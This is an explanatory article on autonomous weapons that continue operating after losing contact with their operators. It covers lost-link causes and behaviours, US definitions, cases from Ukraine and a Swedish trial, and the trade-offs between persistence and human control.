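# Operational risks of autonomous weapons that continue after losing contact with their operators

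## What can a weapon do when it loses contact with its operator?

Armed forces operate many of their drones, boats and ground vehicles remotely, over a radio, satellite or cable link that carries the operator's commands to the machine and returns images and status reports. Engineers call it a lost link when this connection fails or becomes too poor for the operator to see or command the machine. The machine then follows instructions that people gave it earlier. The worst outcome for a survey drone is usually a missing aircraft, but a weapon may still carry out an attack, depending on those instructions.

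In a hypothetical case, a crew sends an armed drone towards a vehicle depot behind enemy lines. Five minutes before it arrives, the operator loses both the video feed and control of the drone. The drone is still flying, and it still has its warhead, camera, computer and some battery charge. The last image showed a military truck at the depot gate, but the truck may since have left, or a civilian bus may have stopped beside it. The crew cannot find out, and could not call the drone back if they did. The drone might turn back, circle, land in a field, destroy itself or carry on. This response is its lost-link behaviour, which somebody chose before take-off, if only by leaving a factory setting unchanged.

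### What the link carries and why it fails

On a small attack drone, the control link connects the pilot's handset to a receiver on the aircraft. It carries the pilot's stick movements to the drone and, in some systems, sends back battery voltage and signal strength, according to Military Machine's *The Anatomy of an FPV Attack Drone* (FPV, or first-person view, means that the pilot steers by the drone's own camera). Video often travels on a separate channel, so either link can fail while the other still works. The operator needs both to supervise the weapon, because without the control link they cannot stop a mistake they see happening, and without video they would not know whether to call off the attack.

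In the war in Ukraine, the best-known cause of a lost link is jamming, or deliberate radio interference. The Christian Science Monitor describes jammers that protect a position with a dome of powerful signals, where pilots lose control of their drones and miss their targets.

Weapons also lose contact for more ordinary reasons. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and distance weakens them. A drone descending towards its target can drop behind a ridge or a treeline just when the operator most needs the picture. A directional antenna works only while it points roughly the right way, so a banking aircraft or a rolling boat can interrupt its own link for a few seconds. Transmitters overheat, connectors shake loose, and cables snag. Crews also sometimes break contact on purpose, because an enemy can detect and locate radio transmissions.

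Many of these causes look the same to the operator. A black screen may mean that the drone has flown behind a hill and will reappear in twenty seconds, that a jammer will block the signal all the way to the target, that a part has failed for good, or that someone has shot the drone down. The drone often has little more information, because its receiver can detect that valid commands have stopped arriving but seldom why. One preset rule therefore has to cover causes that call for quite different responses. For example, a rule to wait for the signal makes sense if the drone is behind a hill but is pointless if the transmitter has failed.

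Losing the link to the operator is different from losing satellite navigation, though jamming can cause both at once. A drone that has lost only its link still has a position fix and can fly home, but if it has also lost satellite navigation, it may have no reliable way to locate home.

### Three classes of weapon

How much a lost link matters depends on what the operator was using it for. Weapons are usually sorted on this basis using the definitions in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy on the subject. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) calls the directive's wording the most commonly cited but notes that no definition is universally accepted, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive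 is also under revision, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The 2023 definitions are still the best place to start because they classify weapons by who picks the target, which is fairly clear.

A **semi-autonomous weapon** engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a general class of target, such as all tanks of one model, does not. Once a person has chosen the target, the weapon may track it, time the shot and steer itself towards it.

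Once activated, an **autonomous weapon** can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A person still activates it and sends it somewhere, but software selects the particular ship or vehicle it hits.

An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon** is an autonomous weapon that an operator can watch and stop while it works. The standard example is the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles and aircraft. A person normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when there are too many incoming threats for a human to track and engage (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

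The semi-autonomous class even includes "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody is steering them. The Department of Defense counts these missiles as semi-autonomous only if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that, when the missile's seeker switches on, the only targets within its reach are the ones the operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on the crew's aim and timing, not just on the weapon's design. If the target drives away during the flight and something else drives in, the missile may home in on an object that no one chose.

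A supervised weapon that loses contact with its operator still has all its software, including the part that selects targets, but the operator can no longer stop it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) classifies machines by what the human can do. In supervised operation, the machine carries on unless the human intervenes, while in fully autonomous operation, the human cannot supervise it or intervene if it fails. By that test, a weapon can go from supervised to unsupervised in mid-flight without any change to its code.

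The Department of Defense defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon fails. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, but these can also cut off the operator who is supposed to intervene. This hardly matters on a ship, where the crew of a Phalanx are a short walk from the gun, but it matters a good deal for a weapon that operators can control only by radio.

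An operator may also be unable to correct a weapon in time when the connection has only partly failed. Scharre points out that even a supervising operator acts late, because signals take time to arrive and people need time to notice a problem and work out what to do. A bad link lengthens those delays, even while the screen still shows a picture.

Scharre divides effective control into two abilities. The first is predicting how the machine will behave where it is going, including the conditions under which it will fail. The second is correcting it when the prediction is wrong. Once the link is lost, operators can no longer correct the weapon, so control then depends on how well people understood the weapon and the place they sent it beforehand.

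Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, objects to talk of humans being "in the loop" because it implies a continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons do not have. In his example, a commander authorises force, an operator launches an air-to-air missile, and the missile finds its target with its own seeker. Nobody can overrule it after launch, so all the human judgment comes beforehand. This is a useful corrective to the idea that a weapon out of contact is something new and monstrous, but the comparison works best for a missile with a short flight towards a patch of sky where a crew has just seen an enemy aircraft. It gets weaker the longer a weapon stays out and the more ground it covers, because what the operator knew at launch goes out of date. Horowitz himself calls an autonomous aircraft with orders to hunt enemy bombers a "harder case",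 and an autonomous tank harder still.

### Three meanings of "continue"

"Continue" can mean at least three things when a weapon loses its link to its operator, so people who argue about whether it should continue are often arguing about different things.

The weapon can **keep navigating** along its route, or towards somewhere it might regain contact, without attacking anything. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can update its position by recognising landmarks such as crossroads, then either return home or fly on through the jammed area until satellite navigation comes back. Few people object to this, though an armed machine that keeps navigating may move closer to people it could hurt.

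A weapon that loses contact can **finish the attack** on a target a person has already chosen. A press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes an example from Ukraine. Two crew members compared the camera image with a digital map, agreed on a building, and handed the attack over to the drone's software. The drone lost its signal on the way down and adjusted its own heading and speed for the rest of the dive. Onboard guidance that keeps a weapon on a target its operator chose is called target lock.

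TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability* examined two Ukrainian videos that their promoter presented as automated attacks and found the claims somewhat overblown. Both showed an autopilot holding the drone's course after the link had degraded or broken, possibly with some automated guidance as well. An autopilot that only holds its course will reach the place where the target was, even if the target has moved, whereas true target lock follows the target.

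A weapon that loses contact may also **find new targets**, searching for and choosing something to hit that no person has picked out. In Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says that a drone called the Hornet can recognise a Russian truck or armoured vehicle and select its own target with no connection to the pilot. "A Russian truck" is a class of target, so if Barros is right, the Hornet in that mode is an autonomous weapon by the American definition. He adds that the precise role of AI in the drone remains unclear.

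On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone struck a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, partly because it carried cameras but no antenna for communicating with an operator, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation. The missing antenna means the drone had no link to lose, and it is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end. By itself, it does not show whether software selected the gas station or someone entered the location before launch, and those would be different kinds of weapon.

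Most weapons in use that continue without contact only finish attacks, as guided missiles have done for decades, whereas most of the dispute about autonomous weapons concerns finding new targets. American policy has made the same distinction. The Department of Defense's older *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required that, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it would not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen.

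The distinction between finishing an attack and finding a new target is easier to define than to build into software. Suppose a drone has locked on to a truck, and the truck passes behind a barn. If the guidance program searches for the truck again and settles on a similar one coming out of the other side, the drone has switched to a new target without anyone deciding that it should.

### The usual lost-link behaviours

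Designers can program a weapon to respond to lost contact in several ways, and continuing the mission is only one of them. The table lists the common choices. Each protects one thing but sacrifices another, and which loss is tolerable depends on the mission.

| Lost-link behaviour | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a preset point | The machine, its payload and its data | The mission; the flight path may also show an observer where the machine came from |
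| Wait, by circling or holding position | The chance that a human regains control and decides | Fuel or battery, time, and safety from enemy fire |
| Land or stop | Some protection for people nearby, if the spot is clear | Usually the machine, which anyone who reaches it can collect |
| Destroy itself | Secrecy of the hardware and data, if the destruction is thorough | The machine and the mission; the blast may hurt bystanders |
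| Keep navigating without attacking | Progress along the route and the chance of regaining contact further on | The ability to redirect or recall the machine in the meantime |
| Finish the attack on a chosen target | The strike that the operator ordered | The chance to call it off if the target has moved or civilians have arrived |
| Find and attack new targets | The mission, even if nobody had chosen a target before contact ended | Human judgment about each target, as well as the chance to call off the attack |

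Designers can program these responses to run in sequence. A drone might circle for two minutes in case the link recovers, then head for home, then land if its battery runs low. Designers can also tie the response to the stage of the mission, so that a weapon turns back if it loses contact on the way out but completes its dive if it loses contact after locking onto a target.

Some weapons cannot use every option when they lose contact. Returning requires fuel and a usable position fix. A loitering munition, a single-use weapon that flies over an area until it finds or receives a target, may have no safe way to land with a live warhead, so its designers have fewer and harsher options.

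"Stop" is also imprecise, because a ground vehicle can halt where it is, but a fixed-wing aircraft that stops flying falls on whatever is below it. "Disengage" is a more useful term. A weapon that disengages stops attacking and searching for targets but can still navigate, observe, wait or return home. A commander who wants attacks to end when contact is lost can therefore have that without giving up the weapon.

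## What do militaries gain from weapons that carry on?

The simplest reason to let a weapon carry on after it loses contact with its operator is that an enemy could otherwise stop an attack just by jamming the link. Advocates of autonomous weapons usually add that the weapons need fewer people to run them and can act faster than people can. But a commander could get much of the staffing and speed benefit from a weapon that stops when contact ends, so it helps to consider these arguments separately from the first.

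### The case for taking people out

Thurnher (2012) made all these arguments in *No One at the Controls*, while he was a US Army lawyer teaching at the Naval War College. He began with staffing. A single remotely piloted aircraft needs scores of people, including pilots, technicians and intelligence analysts, and he expected budget cuts to shrink American forces. He thought weapons that needed fewer supervisors would fill the gap.

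Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, repeated the point and cited an estimate of at least 55 people for one Predator, an American armed drone. That number probably overstates the saving in personnel, because the drone would still need technicians and analysts if software chose the targets. Most of the saving comes from letting one operator oversee several machines, which especially appeals to small armies. Agris Kipurs, who runs the Latvian drone maker Origin Robotics, says that autonomy lets countries such as Latvia and Ukraine field more weapons without the infantry numbers of a larger power, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying a Business Insider report of August 2026.

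Thurnher argued that adversaries were getting better at jamming satellite communications, and that an aircraft that needs a constant connection cannot complete its mission without one. Many drones can at least fly home after losing the link, and a missile that has locked on to its target needs no link, so Schmitt and Thurnher overstated the problem when they wrote that such aircraft cannot operate at all once the link has gone. But they were right that the threat was growing. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* reports that interference on the front line in Ukraine has made countless drones on both sides fall out of the sky before reaching their targets.

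The remaining argument was about tempo. Thurnher expected future battles to move too fast for human controllers to direct their drones in time to counter the enemy. In 2012 he wrote that a force without fully autonomous weapons "may not be able to compete" with one that had them. A year later, he and Schmitt wrote that such a force would "inevitably" fall behind. Both were predictions, because the United States had no fully autonomous weapons in service at the time. Neither article treated autonomy as permission to attack any target, and Thurnher wanted commanders to add their own control measures.

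### Observe, orient, decide, act

The tempo argument rests on the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop, a model of combat usually credited to the US Air Force officer John Boyd. Each side observes the situation, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the situation, so both sides have to observe again. A side that completes the cycle faster keeps changing the situation while its opponent is still working out the previous one. Schmitt and Thurnher describe the slower side as stuck reacting, unable to take the initiative.

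Suppose an artillery crew fires and drives away four minutes later. The other side can hit the gun only if it spots it, identifies it, approves a strike and carries it out within those four minutes. If it can work that fast, other crews have to leave sooner and fire fewer shells, even on days when nobody is targeting them.

A remote operator slows this cycle, because signals take time to travel and the operator has to judge what the gun is and perhaps ask a superior. Software on the weapon can avoid these delays. The US Air Force expected technology to shrink the whole cycle to microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047, according to a plan quoted by Schmitt and Thurnher.

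Machine speed applies only to the computing. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour takes 36 seconds to cover a kilometre, however fast its processor is. Removing the human therefore saves little time unless the human, rather than the flight, is the slowest part of the cycle, in which case it saves a lot. Saving time has no useful effect against a target such as a fuel depot, which will still be there in ten minutes.

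The model also barely accounts for mistakes. In the "orient" step, someone works out whether the vehicle on the screen is a rocket launcher or a crane, and a force gains nothing by getting this wrong faster than its enemy. So "inevitably" was too strong. Speed wins fights in which targets appear only briefly, the human step is slow, and the software interprets the scene about as well as a person would.

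### Speed and persistence

Militaries gain two separate advantages, speed and persistence. A weapon is faster when it doesn't wait for a person's approval, which is possible even while the link works and an operator is watching. Persistence is the ability to keep acting after the link has failed.

A weapon can speed up decisions without being persistent, and vice versa. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode fires without waiting for approval, but its crew can still switch it off. A drone with target lock can carry on after losing contact, but it saves no time on the decision because an operator still has to study the picture and pick the target.

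UNIAN reports that Origin Robotics' Blaze, a drone that intercepts other drones, uses radar detection and computer vision to lock on to its target and chase it, while a person confirms whether to attack. If the link breaks, the drone destroys itself. This design makes the chase faster and reduces each operator's work, but the drone cannot finish an interception after losing contact.

Militaries may also be able to gain much of the available speed without removing the human decision. In June 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that a company had automated 95 percent of an interceptor's engagement cycle, again according to UNIAN. It is unclear whether the 95 percent refers to time, steps or something looser, so the figure means little. The example is still useful because the operator chooses the target and orders the attack, while software handles the tracking and steering, which it does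 quickly and people find difficult.

A weapon that may choose targets while someone supervises it, but disengages when the link fails, keeps most of the speed gain only where links mostly hold. If the link fails in 10 of 100 missions, the weapon works at full speed in the other 90 and loses only the attacks that the failures interrupt. Under heavy jamming, the link might fail in 70 of the 100, leaving only 30 missions at full speed. An enemy who learns that jamming stops the attacks will also have a good reason to jam more.

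A weapon that abandons its attack whenever the signal drops, even for a second, will be slow and easy to stop. Designers can add a short delay before it disengages, but the weapon acts without supervision during that delay.

#### Incoming missiles

Speed and persistence cannot be separated in defence against missiles, where a fast weapon is no use if it stops when it loses contact with its operators. Schmitt and Thurnher list several defensive systems that can engage incoming weapons automatically, including the American Aegis and Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome. An anti-ship missile flying at just under the speed of sound covers its last 10 kilometres in about half a minute. If the ship's defences ceased fire because a cable had failed, the missile would probably arrive before anyone had found the fault, so stopping could be as dangerous as a wrong shot.

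This is a good argument for letting those defences continue, but it does not easily apply to a drone hunting trucks. The defences protect a fixed place or a ship, usually with a crew nearby, and the Phalanx picks out threats by measurements such as speed and altitude. These identify an incoming missile much better than a military truck in traffic. An attacker can also often delay a strike, while the defender cannot wait.

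Interceptor drones fall between the two. In November 2026, restrictions on a satellite service kept Ukraine from intercepting Russian jet-powered drones until they had entered Ukrainian-held territory, the Ukrainian diplomat Denys Senik said in UNN's *Starshield restrictions in Ukraine continue*. A lost link there lets attacking drones fly further before Ukraine can intercept them. Yet the Blaze interceptor destroys itself when it loses its link, which is reasonable over a friendly city if the defenders have a second interceptor ready.

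### Wartime use and trials since 2025

Most public evidence about weapons that carry on after losing contact comes from Ukraine, and much of it comes from people with a reason to make the technology look good. The cases also differ in who chose the target and whether contact had really been lost.

| Case | Who chose the target | Had contact ended? | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian target lock | The operator | Often, through jamming or during a steep dive | Ukrainian drone crews and manufacturers |
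| Operation Spider's Web, June 2025 | Planners chose the air bases and routes; onboard software reportedly detected the aircraft | For some of the drones | The Ukrainian government |
| Molniya drone, July 2026 | Software, if the investigators are right | The drone had no antenna for an operator's link | Ukrainian military investigators |
| Swedish trial, reported September 2026 | Software, inside an area that people had drawn | No, and a pilot stood by | The company that supplied the software |

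#### Target lock

Ukraine developed target lock because its drones kept losing their signal before reaching their targets. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) traces the work to at least mid-2023, when both sides began to concentrate on machine vision, the image-recognition software that target lock uses.

CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes one such attack. A reconnaissance drone spotted a Russian vehicle, and the unit's commander, Heorhii Volkov, ordered a strike from about 20 kilometres away. The link to the attacking drone was patchy, but the drone stayed locked on to the vehicle, and other drones then confirmed the hit. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex used the same kind of guidance against a tank. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, he says there was "absolutely no way" his unit could have hit the tank without it.

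These accounts believably describe how the guidance helps, but they can't show how often it works, because pilots are less likely to tell reporters about failures, such as a drone locking on to a bush.

A drone's own movements can also break its link to the operator. The Hornet, a mid-range attack drone made by Perennial Autonomy, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. According to UNIAN, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons from combat for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that steep dives and hard manoeuvres sometimes turn the antenna away from the satellite. The drone can therefore lose contact during an attack even without enemy jamming.

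This is about the easiest case in which to justify persistence, because the crew can expect the break in contact, it should last only seconds, and the operator has just looked at the target. A Hornet that disengaged whenever its antenna lost the satellite would be nearly useless for diving attacks. Zhluktenko describes the operator choosing the target, whereas George Barros, quoted earlier, says the Hornet can choose its own. Both could be right if the drone has more than one mode.

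Ukrainian specialists are more cautious about longer periods out of contact. One, interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, says an operator can guide a drone to the target area, where it can search by itself if contact ends. He warns that if a drone flew 200 kilometres by itself, an error could build up and make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians. Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, says her company compares camera images with a map to correct the final approach, including after a long loss of communication. She still thinks a person should make the final decision.

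#### When the satellite link failed

Militaries can lose drones that depend on a link and have no good way to carry on without it, as Ukraine did in October 2026. On the night of October 14, drones flying faster than about 160 kilometres per hour lost their connection to Starshield, the military version of Starlink, and drifted until they crashed, according to Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*. One commander told the New York Times that his troops lost more than $1 million worth of drones on their way to Russian targets. NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption* reports that his units stopped almost all operations for three days.

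The connections failed because the service had begun enforcing a speed limit, not because of jamming. Who ordered the limit is disputed. Ukraine's Defence Ministry announced on October 24 that the connections worked again at more than 400 kilometres per hour, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). Mint reports that the limit returned over Russian-occupied areas in early November. UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations*, citing the Institute for the Study of War, describes further drone losses and cancelled missions.

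Russia had a similar experience earlier in the year. It had been extending its drones' range with Starlink terminals until SpaceX blocked Russian users on February 1. The block soon degraded Russia's strikes on Ukrainian supply routes, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*.

A military that controls its weapons through a company's satellites can lose them because of a decision by that company. This is a strong argument for giving a drone something useful to do when its link fails, but a much weaker one for letting it attack by itself. Target lock helps only after someone has chosen a target, and drones that lost contact on the way might have had no target to lock on to.

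Suppose 100 drones set out and 40 lose contact, 15 of them after the operator has chosen a target and 25 before. Target lock could allow at most the first 15 to complete their attacks. The other 25 could fly home, or to a place where the link works again, without attacking anything. They could attack only if a fixed location had been entered before launch or their software were allowed to pick a target. Drifting until they crash is worse than any of these options, and better navigation would solve much of that problem.

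#### Operation Spider's Web

In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks close to Russian air bases and attacked the aircraft parked there. According to IEEE Spectrum, remote pilots in Ukraine launched the drones at the same time, and one of the bases was 4,300 kilometres away, in Irkutsk. Ukraine says the drones hit 41 aircraft.

It also says that some drones lost their signal during the attack. According to UNIAN, those drones used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* makes a stronger claim, that drones used AI to "find and strike" their targets.

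The two descriptions may refer to the same software, but they don't establish whether people or software picked the aircraft. If planners had marked particular bombers in advance, the drones were completing an attack on targets people had chosen. If the warhead would go off beside anything that looked like a bomber, software made the final choice, though only among the aircraft on a base that people had selected. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon might cover even this second case, if the parked aircraft count as a specific group of targets.

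Persistence was also unusually attractive in this operation. The targets were parked in places the planners knew. The attack depended on surprise, so Ukraine could not count on a second chance. Ukraine counted 41 aircraft hit, but it is unclear how many of them were hit by drones that had lost contact. The total therefore shows that the operation worked but cannot be used to measure what the AI added.

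#### The Molniya

The Russian drone in the Zaporizhzhia attack was a Molniya, a small winged type. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), it was apparently trying to reach the gas station when it crashed into a wall, and its wreckage killed the three civilians. Ukrainian investigators also examined wrecks from several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

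Several similar wrecks would make a one-off fault or a missing part less likely. The claim still comes from one side in the war, and it is about what software did in the last moments of a flight that nobody was watching. If the claim is right, Russia has a drone that can choose a target without a link that could be jammed, although this one hit a wall after reaching the city.

At the same time, Russia has been fitting other drones with links to operators. A Ukrainian air force spokesman says in RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones guided live to hit cars* that most Russian missiles and long-range drones follow routes set before launch, but that operators have steered some Shaheds, Russia's main long-range attack drones, towards cars and the mobile teams that shoot drones down. A preset route is little use against a moving car, so a weapon that can work without an operator may still be more dangerous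 with one.

#### The Swedish trial

Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish test in which a drone chose what to bomb inside an area that people had drawn on a map. The drone, a loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors, ran software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. It searched the area, found several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. People had set the ranking rules. A person pressed a button to begin, and a pilot stayed ready to take over.

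The trial demonstrated that the drone could choose a target without approval. It is often taken as evidence that such a drone can fight through jamming, but the link was still up and the pilot could have stepped in. Scaleout claims resilience against electronic warfare, and the mission did not need communications. In a separate test, Scaleout did cut the connection to a computer in a laboratory in Uppsala. The computer kept analysing images offline and sent its stored results when the connection came back. This was a sensible test of the software, but it involved no weapon.

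The drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance and finished the whole mission in under 320. If an operator had taken 20 seconds to look at the chosen vehicle and approve it, the mission would have been roughly 6 percent longer. That delay hardly matters against an engineering vehicle on a test range. It would matter more if one operator had to approve targets for 30 drones at once, so the speed argument depends partly on staffing.

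### What the hit rates measure

Advocates of onboard guidance often cite a hit rate of 70 to 80 percent for drones that have it, compared with 10 to 20 percent for new pilots flying by hand. If these figures are accurate, a new pilot would need an average of 5 to 10 drones per hit, and onboard guidance would reduce that to fewer than 1.5.

The figures are estimates with no clear original source, usually quoted without the number of flights, the kind of target or the amount of jamming. They should not be treated as results of a controlled test. Even if both are accurate, the cases they compare differ in more than guidance. Beginners miss because of jamming, but also because it is hard to fly a fast drone into a moving truck using a flickering camera feed. Target lock helps with both problems, so the gap between the figures combines the benefit of persistence after a lost link with the benefit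 of needing less piloting skill, which has nothing to do with losing the link.

Experienced crews with a good connection hit their targets about as often as guided drones are supposed to. The Associated Press (2026) reports that K-2, one of Ukraine's elite drone units, launched 800 mid-range drones in May 2026, flown by pilots in an office, and hit the intended targets with 650 of them (81 percent). This suggests that guidance looks better when guided drones are compared with beginners than when they are compared with skilled pilots. It does not show that onboard guidance is worthless, because K-2 flew a different type of drone and the count is probably the unit's own.

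Hit rates also depend on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a hit. A rate based only on drones that reached the target area is higher than one based on every drone launched, because it leaves out those that crashed or were shot down on the way. A "hit" may mean that the drone struck something, struck the target the operator had chosen, or put that target out of action.

A proper test would give the same crews the same drones and targets, under the same jamming, with target lock switched on for half the flights. It would record how often contact ended before impact and how many drones struck the wrong object, because a guidance system that doubles both the hits and the wrong hits is less useful than it appears from the usual figures.

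### Keeping the operator connected by cable

Another way to beat jamming is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of very thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the fibre as light, so radio jamming does not affect them. The picture can stay clear when the drone is behind a hill or close to the ground, where a radio signal would often fade. The drone also does not need to send radio signals, so the enemy has no control signal to detect.

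An operator who stays in contact with a drone can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away if a civilian car pulls up. Target lock gets a drone through jamming because it doesn't need the operator for the last part of the flight, but the operator then loses the chance to turn it away.

The fibre also has drawbacks. The spool is heavy, so a drone of the same size has to carry a smaller warhead or battery, and a longer range requires a heavier spool. The fibre can catch on trees, wires or buildings, and the pilot has to avoid turns that would tangle or snap it. Afterwards it lies on the ground, where it may lead someone back towards the launch point.

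It also does not address the other reasons for autonomy. Each drone still needs a pilot for the whole flight, so the army saves no staff, and a person still makes every decision at human speed. And it cannot replace a satellite link on a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres.

Within its range, though, fibre weakens the claim that jamming forces an army to either lose the attack or hand it to software. The army can instead keep the connection by accepting extra weight and a shorter range. It still has to choose what these drones do when they lose the link, because a fibre can break in the last few seconds of an attack, just as a radio link can fail.

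## Why might a commander want the weapon to stop?

A weapon that keeps operating after losing contact can hit the right kind of target in the right place, with no hardware or software fault, and still do something its commander no longer wants. Its orders may have been sensible when the crew loaded them, but the situation has since changed and nobody can send it new ones. Swope (2024), in *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*, argues for AI-enabled weapons partly because drones that lose contact cannot receive their orders, but one of the orders they miss could be an order to stop.

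### Orders that go out of date

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition at nine in the morning to attack enemy military trucks on a ten-kilometre stretch of road. The munition can stay in the air until noon, and its software is allowed to choose which truck to hit. At 9:20 it loses contact with the crew. Several things could happen before noon that would make the commander want to cancel the attack.

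Friendly troops might reach the road sooner than planned. A headquarters normally tells everyone to hold fire in the area the troops are entering, but the munition cannot receive that order. It also may not be able to tell the two sides apart. Ukraine and Russia both use Soviet-designed vehicles, and armies drive trucks they have captured, so software that recognises a truck by its shape may attack a friendly one.

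If a ceasefire begins at 11:00 and the munition destroys a truck at 11:15, the other side will see a violation, and it will have little reason to believe that the weapon was following orders given before the ceasefire. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay that strongly favours autonomous weapons, warns that one side's attacks at machine speed could trigger the other side's autonomous defences. Within minutes, the two sides could be in an exchange that no commander intended, which would be particularly harmful in the first hour of a ceasefire.

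Commanders who agree to a ceasefire also have to know when their own attacks will end. If weapons are designed to disengage when they lose contact, commanders can stop the connected ones by radio and count on the rest to stop within five minutes of losing contact. If weapons carry on without contact, commanders cannot guarantee that the attacks have ended until the last munition runs out of power.

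Civilians might start using the road, for example if a bridge closes elsewhere, and some families may travel in old army trucks. The munition might detect the people inside if its software looks for people and they are not hidden under a canvas cover.

The rules of engagement, which govern when, where and against whom a force may use weapons, might change. For example, headquarters could ban attacks on the road because the two sides have agreed to exchange prisoners there that afternoon. The trucks would look the same as they did before the ban, so the weapon could not detect the change from their appearance.

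The target might also become more useful intact. Analysts may learn that one of the trucks makes a daily trip to an ammunition store they have been trying to find for weeks, in which case they would much rather follow it than destroy it.

Better cameras and software would help a weapon detect the arrival of friendly troops or civilians, which is visible. They would help much less with the ceasefire, the prisoner exchange or the ammunition store, because the commander learns of those changes through messages that the weapon cannot receive. A weapon could therefore become very good at recognising targets and still carry out an attack its commander no longer wants.

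The danger depends mostly on how long the weapon stays out of contact. Suppose that events that would make the commander cancel the order occur at random, about once every ten hours on average. The chance that the order has gone out of date after *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/10). This is about 0.06 percent for a drone that loses its link 20 seconds before impact, and about 23 percent by noon for the munition over the road. The ten-hour figure is invented, but the chance rises with time out of contact whatever the rate. Out-of-date orders are therefore a strong objection to a weapon that searches for hours, but a weak one to target lock in the last seconds of a dive.

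The formula may also understate the risk of long searches, because it assumes that orders change no faster when links are down. But an army often jams hardest when it is moving its own troops or trying to stop an advance, which is also when opposing commanders are most likely to change their orders.

### How a correct attack can give an operation away

An attack on an enemy truck can damage a larger plan, even when the orders are still valid, because it gives the enemy information. The enemy learns that an armed force is within reach and may also learn that an operation has begun. The location of the attack can also reveal the direction of an advance. Defenders can then wake their crews, move their reserves or leave.

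Operation Spider's Web relied on pilots launching drones against several Russian air bases at the same time. A drone that struck half an hour early could have destroyed a bomber and still made the operation less successful, because the other bases might have had time to post guards or move some of their aircraft.

An attack at the wrong moment can also disrupt a plan's sequence, even when the enemy knows a battle has begun. In December 2024, Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only unmanned machines in the initial assault, according to *The Autonomous Battlefield*. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on the defences, while drones watched and attacked from above. The pilots sat in separate places, followed shared video feeds and timed their actions by hand. If a drone in such an attack bombs the trenches too early, the defenders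 have time to recover before the ground vehicles reach them.

But a machine that stops can also disrupt the timing of an operation. A mine-clearing vehicle that halts in the only safe lane blocks everything behind it. It would be better for the vehicle to hold its fire and keep driving, or at least pull aside.

### A reconnaissance team and its armed escort

In a hypothetical mission, four soldiers hide on a wooded ridge 15 kilometres behind enemy lines, watching a bridge. They are to report when the enemy's reserve brigade starts to cross, so that artillery can hit it while its vehicles are close together. An armed drone circles overhead to protect them. Before take-off, planners allowed it to attack any enemy military vehicle that came within a kilometre of the soldiers, because they assumed a vehicle that close would be hunting the team.

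At ten past three on the first night, the drone loses its link. Fifteen minutes later, a supply truck stops on a track 600 metres from the team, and the driver gets out to change a tyre. The soldiers keep still. If the link were working, the operator would see the driver kneeling by the wheel and hold fire. Instead, the drone correctly identifies the truck and measures the distance, then destroys it.

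The drone has followed its orders exactly, but the truck it destroyed is burning below a ridge that overlooks an important bridge, and the enemy soon works out that someone is watching the bridge. By morning, infantry are searching the woods and the team is running for its pickup point. The reserve brigade crosses somewhere else, so the artillery loses its chance to hit it.

If the drone had disengaged when it lost the link, the driver would probably have changed his tyre and left. But the truck could have been carrying a search party, in which case disengaging would have left the team unprotected when it needed the drone.

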